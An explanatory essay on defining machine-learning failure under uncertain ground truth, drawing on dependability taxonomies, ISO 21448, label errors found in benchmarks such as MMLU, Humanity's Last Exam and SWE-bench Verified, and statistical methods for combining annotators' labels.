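# Judging whether a learned model has failed when the right answer is unclear or the input lies outside its domain

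## What it means for a learned model to fail

A road-sign detector is a program that takes an image from a car's camera and reports which traffic sign, if any, the image shows. Suppose engineers have built one for cars sold in a single country, and it receives three images. The first shows a clear stop sign in daylight. The second shows a sign half covered in snow, which some people read as a stop sign and others as a no-entry sign. The third shows a type of foreign sign that the engineers never meant the detector to handle. The detector reports "no sign" for all three. It has plainly failed on the first. It is hard to say whether it has failed on the other two, because the usual test for failure compares an output with a known right answer. People disagree about the right answer for the snowy sign, and the engineers never specified one for the foreign sign.

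A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To train a sign detector, engineers collect many images, and annotators label each one with the sign it shows. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match most of the labels. The engineers keep other labelled images aside for testing and compare the model's output for each image with its label, which serves as the reference answer. Many people call this answer "ground truth", although annotators make mistakes. A specification is a written description of what a system must do. For the detector, it might list the signs to report, the distance at which to report them and the weather in which the detector has to work.

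Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how the parts of a system could fail. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), count it among the basic tools of safety engineering, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as a bottom-up analysis that focuses on a system's components. Engineers fill in a table that lists, for each part, the ways it could fail (its failure modes), the effects of each failure, the likely causes, and the controls that would prevent or catch it. A row for a car's stop-sign detector might give "reports no sign when a stop sign is present" as the failure mode, "car enters the junction without slowing" as the effect, a shortage of snowy images in the training data as the cause, and a digital map that also records stop signs as the control.

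An FMEA row such as "reports no sign" makes sense only against a standard of correct output. Reporting no sign is a failure if there is a stop sign at the roadside and correct if there is no sign. The standard for a pressure valve is easy to write, since the valve should open above a set pressure and stay shut below it. Nobody has an equivalent rule for images. The National Academies note, for example, that it is unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. In practice, engineers use data to specify correct output instead. Since nobody can collect an example of every possible input, this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an image between two training images should get an answer between their labels. An engineer filling in the FMEA has to rely on this assumption for any image the data don't cover.

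### Fault, error and failure

Long before learned models were used in cars, computer engineers had a definition of failure that allows for bad specifications. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its functional specification, which describes that function. The system delivers correct service when its behaviour implements the function, and a failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. This happens either because the service does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function.

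A detector can comply with every line of its specification and still fail, because the specification's writers may have left something out, misread what users wanted or made an unwarranted assumption. Often nobody recognises the event as a failure until its consequences appear, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". If the specification lists forty domestic signs and requires "no sign" for everything else, a detector that outputs "no sign" for a foreign sign complies. A driver who bought the car to commute across a border may still argue that reading the neighbouring country's signs was part of the detector's function. Measuring the detector more carefully will not settle that argument, because the two sides disagree about what the car was for.

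The same vocabulary distinguishes a failure from its causes. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. For example, the detector's training set might contain almost no snowy signs, so training leaves the model with internal numbers that work badly on them. This fault lies dormant all summer. In December the camera delivers an image of a stop sign with a little snow on it, still legible to a person. The image activates the fault and produces wrong intermediate values inside the model, which are an error. The detector fails when the error reaches the output and it reports no sign.

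The car has not failed yet. A component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system, where it causes a new error. Here, the car's planning software works from a description of the junction that omits the stop sign. If the car also carries a map that marks the stop, this redundancy may prevent the error from making the car fail. The car may also halt for an unrelated reason, such as a queue of traffic, in which case the missing sign doesn't affect what it does.

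Whether a system has failed and what caused the failure are therefore separate questions. To answer the first, we compare the system's service with its function. The system has to be named, because the detector can fail while the car does not. To answer the second, we trace the chain backwards and judge where to stop, as the word "adjudged" implies. Everyone may agree that a car ran a stop sign and still disagree about whether the training data, the camera or the specification was to blame. There may be no single cause, because system failures often turn out to have several coexisting faults behind them. An engineer may also discover a fault that has never led to a failure, such as a batch of mislabelled training images.

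Some faults are deliberate decisions. A team that leaves foreign signs out of the specification to save money may have introduced what Avižienis and colleagues class as a deliberate, non-malicious development fault. They observe that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system behaves unacceptably.

### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

Carmakers have a more specialised set of terms for vehicles that can be dangerous even when they do what their developers built them to do. The terms come from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). A companion series, ISO 26262, covers hardware breakdowns and software faults.

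| Term | Meaning | ISO's examples and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The specific conditions under which a driving automation system is specified to function | Conditions can concern place, time, the environment or the system itself, such as vehicle speed |
| Functional insufficiency | An insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency | It can exist in the whole vehicle or in one element |
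| Insufficiency of specification | A specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it | A cruise control follows too closely because its specification of the gap is incomplete; a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign that its specification omits |
| Performance insufficiency | A limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it | Limited computing performance, sensor range or actuation |
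| Triggering condition | A specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour | The circumstance that leads an emergency braking system to mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead |
| Output insufficiency | The result when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element | Alone or with others, it contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle |

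Several of these definitions also cover a system that cannot prevent, or detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver, such as falling asleep while supervising the car.

In the braking example, a car on a highway brakes hard because its emergency braking system has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle. The low accuracy of its perception is the performance insufficiency, and whatever made this sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. The misidentification is an output insufficiency, and the braking is the hazardous behaviour. This resembles the chain of fault, error and failure, with the functional insufficiency corresponding to the fault and the triggering condition to the input that activates it. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.

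The two vocabularies treat harmless mistakes differently. If a detector misreads a parking sign but the car drives no differently, the detector has failed in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. ISO's terms all depend on a contribution to hazardous behaviour or to unchecked misuse, and until someone establishes that link, ISO uses only the term "potential" insufficiency.

Under the ISO terms, the same image of the foreign sign and the same output are classified differently depending on whether the operational design domain includes the road where the sign stands. If it does, the sign's absence from the specification is an insufficiency of specification, much like ISO's own example of the uncommon sign. If the domain excludes that road and the driver switches the system on there anyway, ISO classes the act as direct misuse and treats it as a potential triggering condition.

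ISO defines no term for an image that leaves the right answer open, such as that of the half-covered sign. It does point out, in a note to its definition of a scene, that a complete and objective scene, the ground truth, can exist only in simulation. On a real road, both the car and the human driver have an incomplete, uncertain and possibly mistaken version of it.

### A formal definition and its two assumptions

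Ganesh Pai, a safety researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, expresses failure mathematically in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). Pai writes a learned model as a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. Another function, g, is the true relation between inputs and outputs, which people usually do not know. For the road-sign detector, X contains the images it is meant to handle and Y contains the names of the signs plus "no sign". The detector reports f(x) for an image x, and it ought to report g(x). It is correct on x when f(x) = g(x) and fails otherwise. The operational design domain is the description of X.

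Each input x also has a probability Pr(x) of turning up in use. The model's failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails:

Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), over all x in X for which f(x) ≠ g(x).

If only four images ever occurred, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the detector were wrong on the last two, its failure probability would be 0.10. The trained model is fixed and always produces the same output for the same image, so the randomness comes entirely from which images occur on the road. Moving to different roads can therefore change the failure probability even though the model stays the same.

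Pai applies the definition to an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system examines twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. Pai's safety target allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, from which Pai derives a requirement that the model miss the sign in at most one image in ten. If the misses were independent, the chance of seven or more in twelve images would be about 5 in 100,000, well within the target. The component can therefore fail rarely even when the model inside it fails often. Pai concedes that successive video images are not independent, because snow that hides half a sign in one image will hide it in the next eleven as well, and so uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements. Verifying that a system meets them takes realistic, correlated data.

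Aviation engineers dispute whether a learned model can have failure modes or failure rates. Guidelines for conventional airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a rigorous development process instead. Pai's *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, reported the same split over learned models in a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted error, which sounds much more like a failure rate. The guidance that the committee is writing, ARP6983/ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot.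 In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Whichever side is right, we need a way to decide which outputs are incorrect. Pai's definition provides one, assuming that x belongs to X and that g has a value at x. The clear stop sign satisfies both assumptions.

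The foreign sign breaks the assumption that x belongs to X. The detector still returns an output for it, but the sum excludes the image, so it counts as neither a success nor a failure. Pai makes the pre-processing, or the architecture of the wider system, responsible for keeping such inputs away from the model, so when one gets through, the safeguard may have failed rather than the model. A developer could therefore lower the failure probability by describing X more narrowly. Pai's position discourages this, because it holds that the described domain should include abnormal and extreme inputs as well as normal ones, and that if a model breaks down on them, that suggests the domain was inadequately defined.

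If the specification includes driving in snow, the half-covered sign belongs to X, but it breaks the assumption that g has one value for each image. A stop sign and a no-entry sign with snow in the same places could produce practically the same image, and then no single answer is right for both. In that case f(x) ≠ g(x) is neither true nor false, and the sum is missing a term. Testers can use the label that most annotators chose as g(x), but then the failure probability depends partly on which annotators they asked. Pai avoids the difficulty by assuming that the scene contains nothing that could pass for a No Entry sign. That isn't guaranteed on real roads, where, as the National Academies note, the visual signal can be ambiguous, especially for distant objects and in poor light, rain, fog or snow.

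## Why the correct output can be unclear

When snow covers half of a sign, the image may have no single right answer because two different signs could have produced it. The right answer can also be unclear because an annotator clicked the wrong label. The labeling instructions may not specify whether a stop sign printed on an advertisement counts as a stop sign. In some tasks, such as deciding whether a joke is offensive, people may fully understand the material but disagree because they hold different values. An investigator judging whether a model has failed needs to find out which of these has happened, because each has a different remedy.

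| Source of the doubt | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | An annotator labels a clear stop sign "no entry" | Relabelling |
| Missing information | Snow hides the part of a sign that would identify it | A better input, such as a photograph taken after the snow melts |
| Undefined task or category | A stop sign appears in an advertisement, and the instructions don't mention advertisements | A clearer instruction |
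| Differing values | Moderators disagree about whether a joke about a religion is offensive | Nothing; someone has to choose whose judgement counts |

Annotation uncertainty is doubt that comes from the labelling process and would shrink with more or better annotators. The mislabelled stop sign is the simplest case. Inherent ambiguity is doubt that remains however good the annotators are, because the input does not contain enough information to settle the answer. This kind of ambiguity always depends on which input is used. Someone standing at the snow-covered sign could brush it clean and identify it, but no expert can identify it from the photograph.

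Neither term fits the printed sign or the joke. A hundred more annotators would let us measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it. The image and the text also already contain everything the annotators need.

### Why disagreement does not identify the source

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* against using agreement between annotators to measure label quality, a practice that has been common and assumes each question has one right answer. They represent a labelling task as a triangle of annotator, item and available categories, and a problem with any of the three can produce the same disagreement. In one of their examples, ten people describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", and one each "echo" and "loud". A majority vote keeps only "animal", but everyone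 could be right, since a barking dog is an animal and the recording may well contain footsteps and an echo too.

Disagreement is more informative when we look at it across many items. An annotator who disagrees with everyone else most of the time is probably careless or has misread the instructions. If annotators who usually agree split over one image, the image is probably unclear. If the disputes are concentrated in one category, its definition probably needs work. Dumitrache and colleagues use the first pattern to remove spammers, discarding workers whose agreement with the others falls outside the normal range for the task. They don't intend to punish minority opinions, but the same filter could remove a conscientious person whose unusual values lead them to disagree steadily with the rest.

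Annotators can agree even when the correct answer is unclear. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied skin conditions, for which a doctor may give a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what the doctor sees. They separate the doubt within one doctor's list from the disagreement between doctors. Suppose six doctors each think that a lesion is probably a harmless mole but cannot rule out melanoma. If the form allows only one answer, all six will write "mole" and appear certain. If a project collects only one label per image, a mistake produces no disagreement because there is no other label to compare it with.

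A surer way to find the source is to change one thing at a time. The investigator can ask a careful new annotator to label the same image under the same instructions, then obtain a better image, then rewrite the instructions. None of these tests is perfect, since the new annotator may repeat the old mistake, and people may agree under the new instructions only because the instructions require them to. It also helps to ask the same people again a month later, because a judgement based on their values will probably recur and a slip of the mouse probably won't.

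### Labelling mistakes in test sets

Developers compare models on shared test sets called benchmarks, and the answer keys for question-based benchmarks contain mistakes. MMLU is a well-known multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 of its questions. They found wrong keys for 63 of 69 disputed questions, and the answer that the models shared was correct for 61. The wrong keys affect just over 1% of the questions, which hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but they could account for a fifth of the recorded mistakes of a model that scores 95%.

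The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, is much less reliable. Question writers had to show that leading models got a question wrong, but reviewers did not have to fully verify the reasoning behind the answer if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own AI tools. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published literature, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

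FutureHouse's own examples differ in how far expertise can settle them. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse reads the pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials, so staff should use an ampoule immediately. Anyone who knows the standard well can settle this. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson, an element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that a published survey of the noble gases on Earth leaves it out. More expertise in chemistry would not help much here, because someone first has to decide what counts as a noble gas and as being on Earth.

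Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who made the benchmark, ran their own reviews. In *Humanity’s Last Exam*, they put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They also show that the rate depends on the counting rule. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18% becomes 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. This left 668 questions that needed no change. Two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and a final round of experts approved 1,143 corrected versions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided. Some repairs changed only the explanation,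 which does not affect scores, so not all 1,143 corrected questions had wrong answer keys. Some of the undecided questions lay beyond the reviewers' expertise rather than being inherently ambiguous, and a better-qualified reviewer might settle them quickly.

Corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the benchmark's text-only questions, without changing the models' ranking. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell on these questions from 63 to 28. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Some of the gain in accuracy may be an artefact of the review, because the reviewers used models' answers to find suspicious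 questions and suggest repairs.

One of the repairs also shows how hard it can be to classify a fault. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft to expect the second model to accept if the same model did both jobs. The original key gave "less than 1", because graphics chips perform the two jobs with slightly different arithmetic. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, and classified the fault as an incorrect answer. One could equally argue that the fault was in the question, which didn't specify whether it was about the theory or the hardware.

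*From Small to Large* (2026) counts these kinds of fault separately for a set of medical questions. The auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, saw each question and its answer key but none of the answers from the twelve models under test. It answered each question itself before rating the key. The sample contained 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that all twelve had solved. After a second look, the audit upheld objections to 65 of the missed questions, 60 of the disputed ones and none of the solved ones.

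The answer key was wrong in only 22 of the 125 faulty questions and outdated in 3. In 37 it was correct but another choice was equally defensible, and in the other 63 the question was ambiguous or flawed. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and did not change the ranking, except to separate two models that had been tied. The auditor may share blind spots with the models under test, so clinicians should make the final judgment on these questions, and the paper's release includes the flagged items for them.

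Questions with wrong answer keys are overrepresented among those that models miss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly, missing 98. If it also answers the 20 correctly but is marked wrong each time, wrong keys account for 20 of its 118 apparent mistakes, or 17%. If a better model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly, it misses only about 10 of them, and wrong keys account for two-thirds of its apparent mistakes. As models improve, a recorded failure becomes weaker evidence that the model was at fault. A benchmark that keeps only the questions models get wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did, therefore tends to collect questions with wrong keys.

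### Inputs that lack the deciding information

A failure that many models share may also come from something missing in the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of the answer keys were wrong. Some of the other questions were simply hard. Others depended on an image or referred to other questions on the exam. A student with the whole exam paper could have answered these, but the models received each question alone.

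Missing information is harder to identify in a photograph. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) investigated this with dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five neural network designs, each on five different splits of one public dataset, to sort the images into eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma. All 25 resulting networks misclassified the same 823 images.

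To test whether this could be a coincidence, Cino and colleagues randomly reassigned each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, keeping the number of errors the same. The shuffled errors typically coincided on zero to three images, so 823 was far too many for chance. The test establishes that errors cluster on particular images, but not why. Networks trained on overlapping data could have learned to make the same mistakes.

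As a more independent check, six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of the hard images and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly. They saw some patient data but not the reference labels, and they could answer "Other" when unsure. The researchers excluded images without a clear majority diagnosis, which left 152 hard images and 74 controls. The majority diagnosis matched the reference label for 45 of the hard images (29.6%) and 49 of the controls (66.2%).

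Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed share of matches and c is the share we would expect by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find c, the agreement expected by chance, we multiply each diagnosis's share of the labels by its share of the doctors' answers and add the products. Among the hard images, melanoma accounts for 58 of the 152 labels and 64 of the 152 majority diagnoses, so random pairing would produce a melanoma match about 16% of the time. Adding the other diagnoses brings c to 23%, so κ = (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231) = 0.08. The controls had a more even mix of diagnoses, which lowers c to about 13%, and their κ is 0.61.

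Cino and colleagues also measured agreement among the doctors using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.275 for the hard images and 0.456 for the controls. The doctors recognised a smaller share of the hard cases than of the controls in all eight diagnoses, so the much larger share of melanomas among the hard images does not explain their poor results. They identified 90% of the control melanomas but only 53% of the hard ones, and none of the 14 hard basal cell carcinomas in the comparison.

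Cino and colleagues conclude that the hard images reflect "intrinsic diagnostic complexity" and not merely the networks' limitations. The doctors' results support the second part of that claim, because the doctors were not trained on this dataset. But the controls exaggerate the contrast because they were chosen from images that were easy for every network. A random sample of the dataset would probably have fallen between the two groups. Shared errors could also have causes other than ambiguity.

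One reason is poor image quality. The paper's abstract describes it as a primary driver of the failures, which seems too strong. The doctors struggled with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise poor. Even if all 18 belonged to the hard group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, saying that image quality partly explains the failures and that their cause remains an open question. A blurred photograph lacks information that a new one might supply, so a clinic can deal with it much more easily than with a lesion that looks misleading in any photograph.

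The labels may also be wrong. The doctors agreed with one another somewhat better than their majority agreed with the labels, which suggests that they saw something in common that often did not match the label. For example, their majority called 18 of the 58 labelled melanomas moles. These could be melanomas that looked like moles, or moles that had been mislabelled as melanomas. Examining tissue under a microscope, which is how doctors normally confirm skin cancer, can distinguish the two. Cino and colleagues could trace the labels of only 254 of the 823 hard images. Tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those, so mislabelling is an unlikely explanation for most of them. For the other 569 images, they rely on the high rates of tissue confirmation that other datasets report.

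My reading of the evidence would be too confident if it treated the doctors' failure as proof that the information is absent.

Six doctors and 25 networks could all have missed a cue that a better observer would use. A stronger test would change the input. Cino and colleagues recommend judging algorithms on patients seen in a clinic, where a doctor can touch the lesion and ask about its history. If the same doctors then matched the tissue results, the photographs had lacked information they needed. A second look at the tissue could also show that the label was wrong, by changing the diagnosis.

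### Tasks and categories that nobody defined sharply

Dumitrache and colleagues asked annotators which medical relation a sentence expresses, with options such as "treats", "causes" and "contraindicates". One sentence reports that erythromycin, an antibiotic, failed to treat syphilis in a pregnant woman. The sentence is clear, but it is unclear whether "treats" covers a treatment that failed. An extra line in the instructions would settle this, but a more experienced annotator or a longer extract would not.

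Programming benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and has to change the code. Hidden tests, which serve as the reference answer, then check whether the change is correct. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarding those that looked faulty.

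That screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that were not in the task description. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

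For one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem but chooses another name fails. In another, the original code change fixed three problems but the description covers only one, so a model that follows the description exactly fails the tests for the other two. In both cases, the description and the tests are conflicting specifications of the task.

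The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had struggled with, so we cannot extend it to the other 362. Still, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were close to impossible for anyone working from the description alone. The best models at the time scored 80.9%, close to the 84% that remained. A score above 84% would be suspicious, because the model could have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the description did not.

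OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

How much people agree on the answer to a question about a picture depends partly on the form of the question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines VQA v2, a benchmark for which ten people answered each question, and counts an official answer as disputed if no more than four of them gave it. By this measure, 0.2% of yes/no questions have disputed answers, compared with 20% of questions that ask for a number and 34% of the rest. Some of the difference must come from the pictures, since a crowd is harder to count than a pair of shoes. But open questions, unlike yes/no questions, also let people choose their own wording and level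 of detail, as with the barking dog.

Disputed questions are again more common among those that models fail. Under a stricter rule, which counts a question as disputed only if at most three of the ten people gave the official answer, 13% of all questions are disputed, compared with 53% of those that every model fails. A developer who builds a harder test from these failures would therefore include many questions that people cannot agree on.

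### People who judge by different values

Suppose a website asks annotators to mark offensive comments, and one comment is a joke about a religious ritual. Two annotators understand the joke, know the ritual, and have read the instructions carefully. One marks the comment as offensive because it mocks something that believers hold sacred. The other leaves it unmarked because they think people should be free to mock any belief. Neither has made a mistake, and more context about the joke would not resolve their disagreement.

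This disagreement can look just like one caused by a badly defined category, and the website might respond by adding a rule that mockery of a religious practice counts as offensive. The annotators would then probably give the same label, but the one who defends mockery may still think the rule is wrong. People who label medical sentences, by contrast, are unlikely to mind whether "treats" includes failed treatments, as long as someone tells them. The website has made its labels consistent by taking one side of the disagreement, so a model that gives a different label has broken the website's rule but has not necessarily misjudged the joke.

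Hiring more annotators would not settle whether the comment is offensive either. If 60 out of 100 people marked it as offensive, that would show roughly how common each view was among the people hired. Most of a different hundred, from another country or of another faith, might well mark it as not offensive.

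## Who sets the reference answer

Two groups of a hundred annotators can give opposite answers about the same joke, so somebody has to decide whose answer counts. Developers make this decision, usually without announcing it, whenever they choose a procedure for combining several judgements into one reference answer. The table lists seven such procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
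|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whoever recruits the annotators | One label from each annotator | The most common label | Two careless people outvote a careful one |
| Expert adjudication | A panel or a senior expert | Conflicting labels, often with reasons | One agreed label | A senior or forceful member may sway the panel |
| Later outcome | Whoever follows up the case | A biopsy, a later scan, a sign brushed clean | What turned out to be there | Nobody follows up most cases |
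| Statistical model of annotators | Whoever chooses the model | Many labels from overlapping annotators | A probability for each possible answer | Annotators make the same mistakes |
| Owner of the rule | The body that wrote the rule | The rule and the disputed case | A ruling | The rule does not foresee the case, or its owner has a stake in the result |
| People affected | Whoever defines the group | Judgements from members of the group | The share of the group holding each view | Members disagree, and the group has no obvious edge |
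| AI judge | The developer who picks the judge and writes its instructions | The output and the instructions | A rating, cheaply and at any scale | The judge may favour its own work |

### Counting votes and weighing them

Majority vote works well when annotators are about equally good and make unrelated mistakes. Three people who each get 60% of yes/no questions right will produce a correct majority 65% of the time. But if one of the three is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than relying on the best annotator alone.

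In many datasets, most items get their label from a single annotator. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), describe the usual practice in language research. Two or more annotators label a sample, and the researchers revise the instructions until the annotators agree often enough. A single annotator then labels each item in the full dataset. Agreement on the sample is supposed to guarantee that the other labels are reliable, but people can agree on a wrong answer, especially when an item is hard for everyone. In one project that Carpenter or Passonneau had worked on, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names.

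If we know how accurate each annotator is, we can weigh their votes instead of counting them. Suppose three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and we ask them whether an image shows a stop sign. Before seeing their labels, we consider "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the odds of "yes" are 1. The first annotator writes "yes". They would do this 90% of the time if the answer were "yes" and 10% of the time if it were "no", so their label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two write "no". Each would do this 40% of the time if the answer were "yes" and 60% of the time if it were "no", so each label multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6. Together,

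odds of "yes" = 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4,

which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.8. Majority vote gives "no" for the same image. A detector that reports no stop sign is therefore correct under majority vote and has failed under weighting, although the image, the labels and the detector are the same in both cases. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the first one.

An answer key would let us measure the annotators' accuracies, but if we had an answer key we would not need the annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do without one. Their problem was patient records, in which doctors make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. The method estimates the answers and the annotators' error rates together:

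1. Guess the answer to each item, for example by treating the share of votes for each category as its probability.
2. Pretend that these guesses are right, and use them to estimate how common each category is and how often each annotator mistakes one category for another.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item, weighing the votes as in the example above.
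4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change.

In symbols, let p_i(k) be the current probability that item i belongs to category k, and let N be the number of items. Let π_k be the share of items in category k, and let θ_m(j|k) be the probability that annotator m writes j when the true category is k. Step 2 sets

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(k)

θ_m(j|k) = Σ p_i(k) over the items that m labelled j, divided by Σ p_i(k) over all items.

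Step 3 then sets

p_i(k) ∝ π_k × Π_m θ_m(z_im|k),

where z_im is the label that annotator m gave item i, and ∝ means that we rescale the results so that the probabilities for each item add up to 1. Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure".

The annotators' pattern of agreement contains information about their accuracy. In the example, the first annotator would agree with each of the others on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items, and the two weaker annotators would agree with each other on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If all three are better than chance, only accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 produce these rates, so a statistician could work them out without knowing any of the right answers.

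The condition matters because accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 produce the same rates. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the method cannot tell right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators are usually wrong. It also needs plenty of data. On 100 items, chance could easily turn the expected 52% into 47%, which would make the estimates worthless.

The example gives each annotator a single accuracy, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model. Dawid and Skene's full model has a separate error rate for each way of mistaking one class for another. A detector with forty signs plus "no sign" would need 41 × 40 = 1,640 error rates per annotator, too many to estimate unless each annotator labels a great many images. But the full model can correct for bias. If an annotator calls almost every red sign a stop sign, the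 model can give their "stop" labels little weight and treat their "no entry" labels as strong evidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overturns a majority. Three annotators choose between two senses of a word, one four times as common as the other. Two pick the rare sense, and the third, who is more accurate, picks the common one. The method gives the rare sense a probability of only 0.11. Part of the reason is its rarity, since the same labels would give it 0.34 if both senses were equally common. This matters when labelling hazards, because the method needs more evidence for a rare sign than for a common one.

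Passonneau and Carpenter also tried the method on real data, with up to 25 paid internet workers labelling each use of a word. The method gave most labels a high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. Collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

That certainty depends on the annotators' responses being independent once we fix the true answer, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the key assumption. Suppose ten annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 all write "no" for the half-covered sign. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that "no" is correct are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the same patch of snow misled all ten, they provide little more evidence than one annotator, and the probability is closer to 60%.

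A later model, GLAD, allows for items that are hard for everyone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability that an annotator is right as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is zero, every annotator is right half the time, whatever their ability. GLAD still assumes that each item has one true label.

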